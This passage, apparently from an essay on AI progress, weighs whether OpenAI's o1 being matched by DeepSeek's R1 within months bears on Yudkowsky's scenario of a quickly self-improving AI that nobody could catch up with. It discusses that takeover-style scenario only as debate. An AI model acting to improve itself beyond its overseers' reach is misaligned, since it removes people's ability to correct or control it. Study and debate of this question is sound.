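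This credit is small too, probably no more than a quarter of a bit. The index covers only models whose scores are public. If OpenAI had a prototype in November 2023, about 14 months passed before DeepSeek published R1, although an early prototype is not a finished model that nobody else can match. More importantly, Yudkowsky's scenario involves an AI that can quickly improve itself, and the fact that a competitor could copy o1 in a few months does not show that anyone could catch up with such an AI.
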